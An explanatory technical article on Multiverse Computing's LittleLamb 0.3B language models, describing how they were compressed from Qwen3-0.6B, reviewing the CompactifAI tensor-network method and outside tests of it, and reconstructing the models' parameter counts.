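# LittleLamb: Multiverse Computing's 0.3-billion-parameter open language models

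## What was released, and the background needed to follow it

LittleLamb is a family of three small language models that the Spanish company Multiverse Computing released on 28 April 2026. A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece. Each of these three has about 293 million parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. Multiverse started from Qwen3-0.6B, a model of about 600 million parameters that the Chinese company Alibaba offers for free download, and cut it to roughly half its size with CompactifAI, its proprietary compression technology.

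### The three models

LittleLamb 0.3B is the general-purpose model, for conversation, question answering and assistants that need no outside software. Multiverse Computing (2026) announced it together with LittleLamb 0.3B Tool-Calling, which can also write requests for other programs to carry out, and LittleLamb 0.3B Mobile, a version packaged for phones and similar hardware. All three are on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in the company's MultiverseComputingCAI account as littlelamb, littlelamb-toolcalling and littlelamb-mobile. The company promised to add the mobile model to its chat app within weeks, for offline use.

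Multiverse Computing rounds the size to 290 million parameters in its model card (the page describing a download), *LittleLamb 0.3B*. The Hugging Face user Felladrin used the figure of 293 million in the name of *LittleLamb-293M-RP*, a retrained version of the general model. The cards for the general and tool-calling models list the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the models, including commercially. Alibaba's original model has the same license.

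In its press release, Multiverse Computing says the whole family supports English and Spanish. But its model card, *LittleLamb 0.3B Tool-Calling*, lists only English and notes that the company has not yet tested Spanish for tool calling. The card is more specific, so developers building Spanish-language tools should probably rely on it.

### The company

Enrique Lizaso, now the chief executive, founded Multiverse Computing in San Sebastián in 2019 with the physicist Román Orús, Alfonso Rubio-Manzanares and Sam Mugel. It began as a quantum-software company and worked with the Bank of Canada to simulate how people adopt cryptocurrency, and with Bosch to simulate factory processes. In 2023 it launched CompactifAI, which applies a mathematical tool from quantum physics to language models.

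Since then it has released shrunken versions of other developers' open models in a wide range of sizes. SuperFly, from August 2025, is smaller than LittleLamb, with 94 million parameters. Multiverse Computing's *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data* (September 2026) describes the company's flagship coding model, which has 438 billion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as LittleLamb. The latest release, on 4 December 2026, was Ash, a pair of robot-control models about 60% smaller than the model they derive from, according to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* (2026).

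On 27 July 2026, three months after releasing LittleLamb, Multiverse Computing (2026) announced a funding round of up to $570 million (€500 million), at a valuation of $1.7 billion before the new money. Some coverage, such as SiliconANGLE's *AI model compression startup Multiverse raises $570M at $1.7B valuation* (2026), treated the full sum as already raised. Stanciuc (2026), in *Multiverse Computing targets a $570m Series C at a $1.7bn valuation*, described it as the target of a round that had opened. That fits the company's wording better, because the company named investors with "commitments to date" and said the round might stay open to others.

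### How a model like this answers a question

Suppose a user types "What will the weather be in Paris on 10 February 2026?" into a phone. Software first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname might be split into four. A large table called the embedding has a row for each token in the vocabulary, containing the list of numbers that represents that token inside the model. All later steps are arithmetic on these lists.

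The lists pass through a stack of layers. LittleLamb, like Qwen3-0.6B, uses the transformer design, in which each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much weight every earlier token should get, then mixes in their numbers in that proportion. The list for the last token of the Paris question ends up carrying information from "weather" and "Paris" as well as from the date. The feed-forward part multiplies each token's list separately by large tables of learned numbers. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The software picks one entry as the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

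The numbers in the embedding and in the layers' tables are the parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a vast body of text. The parameter count indicates how much a model must store and roughly how much arithmetic each token requires. It is a less reliable guide to ability, partly because the embedding can take up so much of a small model. Google's Gemma 3 270M, the main rival in LittleLamb's size class, is an extreme case, with 170 million of its 270 million parameters in the embedding and only 100 million in the layers (Lacombe and Kenealy, 2025, *Introducing Gemma 3 270M*).

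Engineers also call parameters "weights", and a model has open weights when anyone may download and run them. Multiverse calls LittleLamb open-source. Outsiders can download, use and alter the finished weights, but they can't repeat the compression that produced them because CompactifAI is proprietary.

Multiverse Computing made the tool-calling model by fine-tuning, a common method of training a finished model further on a smaller and narrower set of examples. The company's *Introducing the LittleLamb 0.3B Model Family* (2026) describes the model as the compressed base plus an extra round of training on function calls and structured output.

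The general model has no forecast to consult, so any specific answer it gives to the Paris question is a guess. The tool-calling model is trained to produce a function call instead, which is a short structured text. Here it contains the function name `get_weather`, the city "Paris" and the date "2026-02-10". The company uses this call as its example in the card. An ordinary program reads the text, queries a weather service and returns the result, which the model then puts into a sentence.

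Both models also inherit two modes from Qwen3-0.6B, and a developer can switch between them with a single setting. In thinking mode, the model writes out some reasoning before answering, for instance about which function fits the question and which date to fill in. Non-thinking mode omits this reasoning. Multiverse recommends thinking mode for mathematics, science and problems with several steps. Thinking mode is slower because every token of reasoning needs its own pass through all the layers.

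### Why anyone wants a model this small

Most people use language models that run in data centers, so the Paris question would normally travel to one and back. Running the model on the device removes that trip, but the model has to fit in the device's memory. Each parameter takes two bytes at the usual 16-bit precision. In *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, Maliakkal, Makin and colleagues (2026) report that Mistral-7B, a relatively small model with about 7 billion parameters, needs 13 GB. They put the memory of most smartphones and other edge devices (hardware at the user's end of the network) at 1 to 4 GB in one place and "often less than 8 GB" in another. The first range looks low for recent phones, but Mistral-7B is too large for either. At 16-bit precision, 293 million parameters take about 0.6 GB.

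Battery life also matters. Maliakkal and colleagues report that phones running language models continuously can lose 2 to 5% of their charge per minute, even with models stored at reduced precision. For Gemma 3 270M, Lacombe and Kenealy cite an internal Google test on a Pixel 9 Pro phone in which 25 conversations used 0.75% of the battery. They do not say how long the conversations were, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to explain the interest in models this small.

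The other reasons are cost and privacy. A model on the user's own device has no server bill, and the text never leaves the device, which matters for medical notes or company documents. The model also works without a connection, although the Paris question would still need one to fetch the forecast. A command such as turning on the flashlight, one of the actions in the public dataset that Google's *Fine-tune FunctionGemma 270M for Mobile Actions* uses, can run entirely offline. The model turns the request into a function call, and the phone carries it out.

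*Multiverse unveils LittleLamb open-source AI models* (Salivio, 2026) connects the release to the political debate over European AI sovereignty, which has mostly been about who owns the data centers and computing power. Multiverse argues that it also matters whether a model can run locally. A product that has to call a foreign cloud service every time someone uses it is still dependent on that service, even if Europeans own some servers. Salivio mentions industrial systems and defense-related settings as places where this could matter. The argument does less to address who builds the models, since LittleLamb's starting point came from Alibaba.

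Models this small are far less capable than the strongest systems. Many of the tests that developers use to compare those systems can't measure the gap, because small models barely score on them. Multiverse names four in the general model's card: GDPval-AA (professional work tasks), Terminal-Bench Hard (work at a computer's command line), AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) and CritPt (research-level physics). It writes that they give "no discriminative signal" at this size, as Qwen3-0.6B, the original model, scores near zero on them. The tests also can't show whether compression made the model worse, because the original's scores could hardly drop further.

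The programmer Simon Willison tried a model of similar size, Google's Gemma 3 270M, as a 241 MB download and described the results in *Introducing Gemma 3 270M*. The model could answer very basic questions, such as what the capital of France is. Willison asked it about a dozen times to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle, and never got more than a blank square. LittleLamb may well do better, but a model this small can't be expected to match a frontier chatbot.

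Google's Lacombe and Kenealy advise developers to use Gemma 3 270M for high-volume, well-defined jobs, such as sorting messages or pulling names out of documents, preferably after fine-tuning. They say it is not meant for complex conversation. Multiverse recommends LittleLamb 0.3B for a wider range of uses, including chatbots, reasoning, and general knowledge, mathematics and science questions.

### Four ways to shrink a model

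Developers who want a small model can train one from scratch, as Google did, or shrink a larger one. There are four usual ways to shrink a model.

Quantization keeps every parameter but stores each with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. In a recent and rather extreme case, Bonsai 2, the startup PrismML limited each parameter of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to three possible values (−1, 0 and +1). The resulting model takes up 5.9 GB and, by PrismML's own estimate, retains about 98% of the original's performance, according to InternetUA's *Потужний ШІ тепер важить менше за гру* (2026).

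Pruning deletes parameters that seem to contribute little, either one by one or in whole units such as layers. Multiverse Computing's *Pruning LLMs Like a Physicist* (2026) treats choosing which blocks to remove as a kind of optimization problem that physicists first studied in magnets.

In distillation, a small "student" model trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. The student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the correct token alone.

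Low-rank factorization replaces a large table of parameters with the product of two thinner ones. For example, a 1,000-by-1,000 table holds a million numbers. If the product of a 1,000-by-100 table and a 100-by-1,000 table is close enough to the original, the two smaller tables can replace it with only 200,000 numbers in total. CompactifAI, as the company describes it, is closest to this family of methods because it uses tensor networks, which represent a large table as a chain or web of smaller linked ones.

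Developers often combine these methods. *Compression Trinity* (2026), a survey of the field, presents such hybrids as a promising way to reach high compression without losing accuracy, and notes that low-rank methods are also used for fine-tuning. The methods damage models in different ways. In *UniComp*'s (2026) tests, quantized models stayed close to the originals on multiple-choice knowledge questions and did better overall than pruned or distilled ones. Pruned models kept much of their knowledge but lost far more of their reasoning. For example, a version of Llama 3.1 8B pruned with a method named Wanda retained about 84% of the original's performance on knowledge and 40% on reasoning. These percentages may not apply to Qwen3-0.6B, which is less than a tenth the size of Llama 3.1 8B, but they are a good reason to check a compressed model on more than one kind of test.

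### What the company claims for LittleLamb

In the press release, Multiverse claims that both the general and the tool-calling model outperform the original Qwen3-0.6B, and models in the class of Gemma 270M, on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from many academic fields. It also claims speed gains over the base model, both in time to first token and in total output. It claims that the mobile model turns spoken-style requests into phone actions more accurately than models in the Gemma class.

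Multiverse Computing says CompactifAI can make a model up to 95% smaller with a loss of only 2 to 3% in precision, compared with what it says is an industry norm of 20 to 30% for comparable compression. Lizaso said the company had shown that "compression doesn't require sacrificing intelligence or capability". LittleLamb is compressed much less than 95%, with about half of the base model's parameters removed.

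## The compression method: the 2024 paper and the 2025 outside test

The 2 to 3% figure predates LittleLamb and comes from work on a much larger model. *CompactifAI* (Tomut, Jahromi and colleagues, 2024) described Multiverse's compression method and tested it on LLaMA-2 7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model. Two of the company's founders, Mugel and Orús, co-wrote the paper. The first version was posted in January 2024, and a revised one with different tests followed in May.

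The method first measures how much compression each part of the model tolerates. It then replaces the large tables of parameters in the attention and feed-forward parts with chains of smaller tables, and drops whatever contributes least. It leaves the embedding unchanged. A short round of retraining, known as healing, recovers some of the lost accuracy.

### Turning one table into a chain

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a matrix, here a rectangular table of parameters, as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, and its weight, called a singular value, measures how much it contributes. In symbols, W = UΣVᵀ, where W is the matrix, U holds the columns, Vᵀ holds the rows and Σ holds the singular values from largest to smallest. Keeping only the patterns with the largest singular values gives the closest approximation to W possible with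 that number of patterns, measured by total squared error. Eckart and Young published this result in 1936.

A single SVD gives ordinary low-rank factorization. Tomut and colleagues use several SVDs in a row to build a matrix product operator, a chain of small tables called cores in which neighboring cores share a link. To recover one entry of the original matrix, a program takes a slice from each core and multiplies the slices. The size of the links is called the bond dimension, written χ.

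The paper's example is a 216-by-216 matrix, which has 46,656 parameters. (The January version has 256 by 256, but its formula only fits 216.) Since 216 is 6 × 6 × 6, three digits from 0 to 5 can stand for any row number, and three more for any column number. Six digits then identify an entry. Javanmard, Pandit and Mardani (2026), in *Compressing Transformer Language Models via Matrix Product Operator Decomposition*, spell out the standard algorithm, which runs as follows on this matrix:

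1. Pair the first row digit with the first column digit. There are 36 such pairs, and 1,296 combinations of the other four digits, so the same numbers fit in a 36-by-1,296 table. Nothing is lost yet.
2. Apply an SVD to this table and keep the χ largest singular values. The columns that go with them form the first core, with 36χ numbers.
3. Multiply the singular values into the rows that go with them. Rearrange the result, which has χ rows and 1,296 columns, into a table of 36χ by 36.
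4. Apply a second SVD and again keep the χ largest singular values. This gives a middle core with 36χ² numbers and a last core with 36χ.

The chain therefore has 72χ + 36χ² parameters. At χ = 10 that is 4,320, about 9% of the original, and at χ = 24 it is 22,464, a little under half. Because of the squared term, the savings are almost gone by χ = 35, where the chain is only 36 parameters smaller than the matrix. At χ = 36 it has 49,248 parameters, more than the original, and the SVDs no longer discard anything, because neither table has more than 36 singular values. An exact copy in this format therefore takes more space than the matrix, so the method saves space only if the model can do without many of the patterns.

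Javanmard and colleagues measured the error on PicoGPT, a toy model with about a million parameters. On matrices filled with random starting values, the average error was 34% at χ = 4, 11% at χ = 16 and 5% at χ = 32. They also trained versions of the model in chain form from the start. The χ = 16 version had 191,872 parameters instead of 1,020,224, and predicted the next character of Shakespeare correctly 51.6% of the time, against 52.8% for the ordinary model. This is good evidence that a language model can work in chain form, but weaker evidence that a finished model can be compressed this way, because these chains were not fitted to existing matrices.

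### What "quantum-inspired" means

Physicists developed these chains to simulate systems of many interacting quantum particles. The number of values needed to fully describe such a system grows exponentially with the number of particles. A chain needs far fewer when the correlations between the particles are limited, and its bond dimension, χ, sets how much correlation it can represent. Tomut and colleagues apply the same idea to a neural network. In their account, reducing χ removes the weaker correlations between neurons in a layer but keeps the neurons.

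The word "quantum" refers only to where the mathematics comes from. The method uses no quantum computer. Tomut and colleagues ran their January benchmark on one Amazon cloud machine with eight Nvidia A100 chips. Mathematicians call the format a tensor train, and Javanmard and colleagues trace its use in neural networks back to 2015. Tomut and colleagues believed they were the first to apply it to large language models.

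Tensor networks can also take other shapes, such as rings, trees and grids. *When AI meets quantum information* (2026), a review, finds that chains still dominate neural-network compression because they balance expressiveness and computation well. The other shapes require more computation, and their software is less mature.

### Choosing the layers, and healing

LLaMA-2 7B has 32 layers, each with four attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices. To find out which matrices tolerate compression, Tomut and colleagues compressed them at various bond dimensions and measured the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They show the results for four layers, two near the start, one in the middle and the last.

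The early layers were the most fragile, and the paper advises against compressing them below 50% of their size. Matrices from the middle layers onward could shrink to 10% without much loss. The last feed-forward matrix in each layer was more sensitive than its neighbors, so the paper advises leaving it uncompressed in every layer. Kozyrev and Maiboroda (2026), who built a competing system, point out in *Minima* that people still have to turn such measurements into a plan by inspecting the curves, choosing a level for each layer, and starting again if the target size changes.

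Healing is necessary because each SVD approximates one matrix without accounting for errors in other layers, and those errors add up as a token's numbers pass through the model. During healing, ordinary training adjusts the numbers in the cores so that the compressed layers work together again. The bond dimensions, and so the size of the model, can stay fixed. Tomut and colleagues found that training the compressed model took about half as long as training the original, largely because less data had to move between processors.

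Healing also makes compressed models harder to judge, because the extra training might improve a model's score on related tests regardless of how well the compression worked. In their January experiment, Tomut and colleagues controlled for this by giving the original model the same extra training.

### The results on LLaMA-2 7B

In that experiment, a bond dimension of about 100 cut the model from 7 billion parameters to 2 billion. Its size fell to 3.7 GB, about 30% of the original at 16-bit precision. The first published measurement of the quality lost to compression came from only one task, summarizing news text from two public datasets. The compressed model kept about 90% of the original's ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

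The *CompactifAI* project page from EuroHPC JU, the European Union's supercomputing body, calls this work "phase 1". It lists a grant of 50,000 core hours, starting in June 2024, for wider tests that would include mathematics and reading comprehension.

The May version of the paper already had five benchmarks. It also combined the tensor networks with quantization, and the "2% to 3%" accuracy drop comes from this version. Tomut and colleagues labeled their two compressed models "88%" and "93%" for their reductions in memory. The table compares them with the original model and with plain 4-bit quantization.

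| Version of LLaMA-2 7B | Parameters | Size | Reduction from 32-bit | Reduction from 16-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, 32-bit | 7 billion | about 27 GB | – | – |
| Original, 16-bit | 7 billion | about 13.5 GB | 50% | – |
| 4-bit quantization only | 7 billion | 3.4 GB | 87% | 75% |
| CompactifAI "88%" | about 2 billion | 4.1 GB | 85% | 70% |
| CompactifAI "93%" | about 2 billion | about 2 GB | 92% | 84% |

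Both labels are slightly generous, but the baseline matters more. The 93% reduction is relative to 32-bit storage, and developers usually run models at 16 bits, which halves the size without any compression. The tensor networks removed about 70% of the parameters, and the rest of the reduction came from quantization.

The advertised loss of 2 to 3% doesn't hold for all five benchmarks either. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the original scored 23.05 and the 93% version scored 17.74, a drop of 5.3 points, or 23% of the original score.

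The method did worse against quantization. The 4-bit model was smaller than the 88% version (3.4 GB against 4.1 GB) and still scored higher on four of the five tasks, so quantization, the standard technique, was the better choice for a model of about 4 GB. The 93% version is easier to justify because it reached a size that 4-bit quantization alone did not.

These are old results on an old model, and LLaMA-2 7B is more than ten times the size of the model behind LittleLamb. Multiverse says larger models benefit more from its compression, in both accuracy and energy use. If so, the loss on a 0.6-billion-parameter model would probably be greater than the 2 to 3% measured on a 7-billion-parameter one.

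### From "93%" to "up to 95%"

Multiverse Computing kept advertising a 2 to 3% drop in accuracy while changing its other figures. In April 2025, the company released compressed versions of two newer Llama models and said CompactifAI could cut size by up to 93% with the same drop in accuracy (Multiverse Computing, 2025). It contrasted this with an "industry-standard" loss of 20 to 30% for techniques that compress by 50 to 60%.

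By 11 June, when Multiverse Computing (2025) announced a paid service for its models, the maximum had risen to 95%, with the same loss. The company's funding announcement a day later (Multiverse Computing, 2025) repeated both numbers. That October, Fortune (2025) reported the company's claim of a 2 to 3% loss for its "Slim" series, which includes the two Llama models from April that Multiverse had described as 80% compressed.

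In the LittleLamb release, Multiverse Computing (2026) again claimed compression of "up to 95%". It described a 20 to 30% loss as the industry norm "at comparable compression rates", whereas a year earlier it had given the same loss for compression of 50 to 60%. Neither release cites a test for the norm, and no published experiment appears to support the 95% figure. The closest match is the 93% model of May 2024, with the baseline and math score described above.

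Independent measurements don't support a single norm. In *UniComp*'s tests on Llama 3.1 8B, two methods of 4-bit quantization, which makes a 16-bit model roughly 75% smaller, lost less than 1% on knowledge questions and 13 to 19% on reasoning. Two methods that pruned half the parameters lost more than 50% on reasoning. A norm of 20 to 30% therefore overstates the loss from quantization and understates the loss from pruning on reasoning tasks.

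### Sopra Steria's test

In July 2025, Fovet, Chamoli and colleagues published *Multiverse Computing CompactifAI*, an outside test of the CompactifAI method. They work at the IT services company Sopra Steria, in a team that tries to reduce the energy use of AI, and they wanted to know whether the method was good enough to promote in the company's projects.

The 2025 outside test compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version compressed with CompactifAI, on the same rented server with a single Nvidia V100S chip. Both models answered 104 questions twice, once with a limit of 200 tokens per answer and once with a limit of 1,000. The questions covered general knowledge, science, places and dates, programming, and passages of supplied text.

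The compressed model used 30% less energy with the short limit and 39% less with the long one. Part of the saving came from shorter answers. With the long limit, the model wrote 18% fewer tokens and used about 26% less energy per token. Total time also fell by 18%, from 28.8 to 23.6 minutes, so the compressed model must have produced each token at almost the same speed as the original.

That is well short of the 40% faster inference and 84% greater energy efficiency that Multiverse had advertised in April for its compressed Llama 3.1 8B. An 84% gain in efficiency would mean about 46% less energy for the same work. The two sets of figures may come from different compressed versions or different hardware, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

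Fovet and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answer the same questions and scored both Llama models' answers against GPT-4o's. All six scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Score | Compressed, 200 tokens | Original, 200 tokens | Compressed, 1,000 tokens | Original, 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE (word overlap) | 0.2545 | 0.2471 | 0.2022 | 0.1835 |
| BLEU (phrase overlap) | 0.1776 | 0.1321 | 0.1774 | 0.1319 |
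| Semantic similarity | 0.7775 | 0.7752 | 0.7627 | 0.7514 |
| Factual correctness | 0.5732 | 0.6072 | 0.5845 | 0.5873 |
| Answer correctness | 0.5579 | 0.5530 | 0.5876 | 0.5714 |
| Response relevancy | 0.7152 | 0.7224 | 0.7051 | 0.7244 |

The compressed model did better on four of the six scores at both limits, and the original did better on factual correctness and relevancy. I would not conclude much from most of these gaps.

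With only 104 questions and no margins of error, a difference of 0.002 in semantic similarity could easily be chance. The word-overlap scores measure resemblance to GPT-4o's phrasing, so a shorter answer can score higher without being more accurate. The 200-token limit also cut most answers off partway through.

Factual correctness is probably the measure closest to what users care about. The original model scored 0.034 higher on it with the short limit and 0.003 higher with the long one. Fovet and colleagues calculated it only for questions that came with a supplied text, and there may have been as few as 10 of these. Overall, the test suggests that compression did little damage to everyday question answering, but it had no mathematics category, which is where the compressed LLaMA-2 lost the most.

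Fovet and colleagues list several limits of their study. They tested one model with one software framework (PyTorch), and suspect that a faster framework would change the energy figures. They had no data on the energy used for compression, so they could not calculate how much the compressed model must be used before its energy savings offset that amount. They also did not compare CompactifAI with any other compression method. From earlier experience, they put the energy savings of quantization at 20% in one passage and 30% in another, with large losses in accuracy. Given how well 4-bit quantization did on LLaMA-2, a direct comparison with quantization would have been the most useful addition.

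### Tensor networks against other methods in 2026

Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression*, made that kind of comparison for tensor methods in general, but not for CompactifAI. In one test, on LLaMA-2 7B, they turned the matrices in seven of the middle and later layers into chains of 12 cores, which cut the model's size, not counting the embedding, by 21%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 6.63 to 19.44, and a brief repair lowered it only to 14.90.

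Across their experiments, tensor methods never beat ordinary matrix factorization at the same level of compression. On another model, GPT-J 6B, rounding the parameters to 4 or 8 bits did better than both. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger relative of LittleLamb's base model, a tensor method substantially damaged the model, while a matrix-based method kept it close to the original.

Their explanation is that an SVD minimizes the total squared error over all entries of a matrix (the Frobenius norm of the error), while the model's behavior depends more on how far the error can shift the matrix's output for a given input (the operator norm). An approximation can score well on the first measure and badly on the second. For a matrix whose shorter side is 4,096, as in LLaMA-2 7B, the two measures can differ by up to a factor of 64.

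Some individual parameters, called super weights, also matter far more than their size suggests, and deleting just one can ruin a model. Because a super weight adds little to the total squared error, an SVD tends to discard it early. In one LLaMA-2 matrix, Zagitov and colleagues had to keep at least 1,500 singular values to restore one super weight.

This is a serious objection to tensor networks without healing, but it isn't conclusive against CompactifAI. Zagitov and colleagues deliberately kept the repair light, training a small set of added parameters for 100 steps, and they make no claim about full retraining. They also shrank the feed-forward matrices in a few layers roughly 400-fold, while Tomut and colleagues used a larger bond dimension and chose which layers to compress by testing.

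Minima, a system by Kozyrev and Maiboroda, is closer to CompactifAI's method. A small neural network predicts which parts of a model are sensitive, three kinds of tensor network compress the rest, and the compressed model is then trained for a few thousand steps to recover accuracy. Minima cut Qwen3-32B from 32 billion parameters to 20.8 billion. The model's MMLU score fell from 64.1 to 63.3 and its GSM8K score from 23.0 to 22.6. These losses are much smaller than in the LLaMA-2 experiment, but the model was also compressed much less.

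However, the baseline scores are hard to believe. A GSM8K score of 23.0 is about what LLaMA-2 7B achieved, and *UniComp* reports 86.66 for Qwen2.5-7B, an older model less than a quarter of the original's size. The test setup may have lowered the original model's scores, which would also make it harder to see how much compression hurt performance.

Minima also shows why a smaller model isn't automatically faster. A chain replaces one large multiplication with several small ones, which graphics chips handle less efficiently. Kozyrev and Maiboroda wrote their own low-level code to raise the speed from 40 to 50 tokens per second. Javanmard and colleagues' software avoids the problem by rebuilding the full matrix each time, but that loses the savings in working memory. Other groups have designed processors for tensor trains, and the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) includes several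 of these processors.

It is uncertain how much of the 2024 algorithm was used to make LittleLamb. By 2025, Fovet and colleagues were describing CompactifAI as tensor networks combined with other techniques. In its introduction to the family, Multiverse Computing reports cutting the parameters outside the embedding by roughly 50% but does not name the steps it used.

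## From Qwen3-0.6B to 293 million parameters

Multiverse has not explained how it shrank Qwen3-0.6B, but the dimensions of the finished model show what it removed. Most of the reduction comes from a smaller hidden width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. The hidden width is 1,024 in Qwen3-0.6B and 544 in LittleLamb.

### How Alibaba trained the base model

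Qwen3-0.6B is the smallest of the eight models in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) by the Qwen Team, Alibaba's language-model group. The team trained all eight on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. The models learned general language and world knowledge from roughly the first 30 trillion tokens, then trained on another 5 trillion with more science, mathematics, code and reasoning. The last stage used hundreds of billions of tokens of longer text to extend the models' context length from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. Older Qwen models produced part of the data by extracting text from PDF-like documents and writing textbooks, exercises and code.

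For Qwen3-0.6B, that works out at about 60,000 training tokens per parameter. The resulting model was strong for its size, scoring 52.8 on MMLU and 59.6 on GSM8K before any training as an assistant. Google's Gemma 3 1B, which has more parameters, scored 26.3 and 2.2 on the same tests, and guessing gives about 25 on MMLU. These results make Qwen3-0.6B a sensible starting point for a company that wants a very small model. However, so much training may also make the model harder to compress, since fewer of its parameters are likely to be redundant.

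The Qwen Team turned its largest models into assistants in four stages. It fine-tuned them on long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) on problems with checkable results. Next, it fine-tuned them on a mix of answers with and without written-out reasoning, and finally it used more reinforcement learning on over 20 kinds of tasks.

Qwen3-0.6B skipped these stages and learned by distillation from larger Qwen3 models. It first trained on answers that the larger models had generated in both thinking and non-thinking mode. It then generated its own answers, and training moved its next-token probabilities toward those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. According to the Qwen Team, distillation gave better results than the four stages and took a tenth of the computing time.

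The two modes come entirely from this training. The training examples without reasoning contain an empty reasoning block, so software can turn thinking off by inserting an empty block at the start of the answer, and the model then goes straight to the reply. Because both modes use the same parameters, Multiverse only had to compress one network, though compression could still damage one mode more than the other.

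### Counting the parameters

These models run several attention "heads" in parallel. Each layer of Qwen3-0.6B has 16 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so two query heads share each key-value head. A query head turns the current token's list into 128 numbers, and the model compares these with 128 numbers that the key-value head computed for each earlier token.

The feed-forward part of a layer expands each token's list to a greater length, the feed-forward width, and then shrinks it again. A configuration file on Hugging Face for a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B gives a feed-forward width of 3,072, along with 28 layers, a hidden width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of 151,936. That is enough to count the parameters:

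- **Attention, per layer.** The query matrix is 1,024 by 2,048 (16 heads of 128 numbers). The key and value matrices are 1,024 by 1,024 each, and the output matrix is 2,048 by 1,024. Together they have 6,291,456 parameters.
- **Feed-forward, per layer.** Three matrices of 1,024 by 3,072 have 9,437,184 parameters.
- **All 28 layers.** 28 × 15,728,640 = 440,401,920.
- **Embedding.** 151,936 × 1,024 = 155,582,464.

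The total is just under 596 million. This excludes about 65,000 scale factors, about 0.01% of the model, in the normalization steps, which keep the numbers in each list at a steady size.

Qwen3-0.6B uses the same embedding table to turn tokens into lists of numbers at the start and to score every possible next token at the end, so the parameter count includes the table only once. The count also includes 267 more rows than the 151,669 vocabulary entries in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. The extra rows are probably padding, since the total of 151,936 rows is a multiple of 128 and graphics chips work best with such sizes.

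The most detailed source for LittleLamb is the command Felladrin published for further training of the role-play version. It sets the hidden width to 544 and the feed-forward width to 2,560, and keeps the 28 layers, the 16 and 8 heads and the head size of 128. The vocabulary is also unchanged. The same calculation gives the right-hand side of this table.

| Part | Qwen3-0.6B | LittleLamb | Removed |
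| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 176.2 million | 93.6 million | 46.9% |
| Feed-forward | 264.2 million | 117.0 million | 55.7% |
| All layers | 440.4 million | 210.6 million | 52.2% |
| Embedding | 155.6 million | 82.7 million | 46.9% |
| Total | 596.0 million | 293.2 million | 50.8% |

These dimensions come from a fine-tuned copy, but ordinary fine-tuning changes the parameters' values, not their number. The training program also stops with an error if the dimensions in the command don't match the file. The dimensions also agree with the sizes of the 8-bit and 4-bit versions that Felladrin published. Only the matrices in the layers drop to 4 bits in the 4-bit version, which should save half a byte for each of 210.6 million parameters, or 105.3 MB, and the two files differ by exactly that much. Multiverse's own figures of 290 million total parameters, 16 query heads and 8 key-value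 heads fit as well.

### What the "50%" refers to

Multiverse Computing describes the reduction in several ways. In its press release, the company says each model reduces the "base architecture" by about 50%. The general model's card lists a 50% compression rate "from base 0.6B" in one place and a reduction of about 50% relative to non-embedding parameters in another. The launch post also describes the reduction relative to non-embedding parameters.

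The table shows that the layers shrank by 52%, the embedding by 47% and the whole model by 51%, so every version of the claim is right to within a few points. The launch post's wording could still mislead, because it suggests that the embedding didn't change. In that case the model would have about 376 million parameters, with 220 million in the layers and 156 million in the embedding.

All the parts shrank by similar amounts because every matrix in the model has the hidden width as one of its two sides. With d for the hidden width and f for the feed-forward width, the count is

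parameters = d × [28 × (6,144 + 3f) + 151,936]

where 6,144 is the combined width of the four attention matrices. Reducing d from 1,024 to 544 and changing nothing else would have left 316.6 million parameters. Reducing f from 3,072 to 2,560 removed the other 23.4 million. The narrower hidden width therefore accounts for about 92% of everything Multiverse took out.

With f at 2,560, the largest multiple of 32 that brings the total below half of the original is 544. Multiverse may well have chosen it to reach a 50% target, though the company doesn't say so.

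Alibaba's own small models differ from each other in much the same way. According to its configuration file on Hugging Face, Qwen3-1.7B has the same number of layers and heads and the same head size as Qwen3-0.6B, but twice the hidden and feed-forward widths. LittleLamb looks like the next step down in that series, except that its feed-forward part is relatively wide.

LittleLamb could keep the base model's attention heads because the Qwen3 format sets their size separately from the hidden width, as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows. In many older designs, the sizes of the query heads have to add up to the hidden width, so a narrower model needs fewer or smaller heads. In LittleLamb they add up to 2,048, almost four times the hidden width. Because LittleLamb keeps all 8 key-value heads, its KV cache, the working memory for earlier tokens, is as large as the base model's.

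### An ordinary Qwen3 model

The seven plain matrices in each layer of LittleLamb, together with the embedding, account for all 293 million parameters, so the released file contains no tensor networks. A model compressed as in the 2024 paper would contain chains of small tables, and software would need special code to multiply them.

The released LittleLamb model is an ordinary Qwen3 model with narrower layers, so it works with standard software. Multiverse Computing's model card shows how to load it without custom code in Transformers, a widely used library, using any version recent enough to support Qwen3. A Hugging Face user called nightmedia converted LittleLamb for Apple computers with an unmodified public tool, and Felladrin trained it further in a program configured for Qwen3 models.

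This has a practical advantage, since the model runs wherever Qwen3 runs. It also avoids the slowdown that chains can cause.

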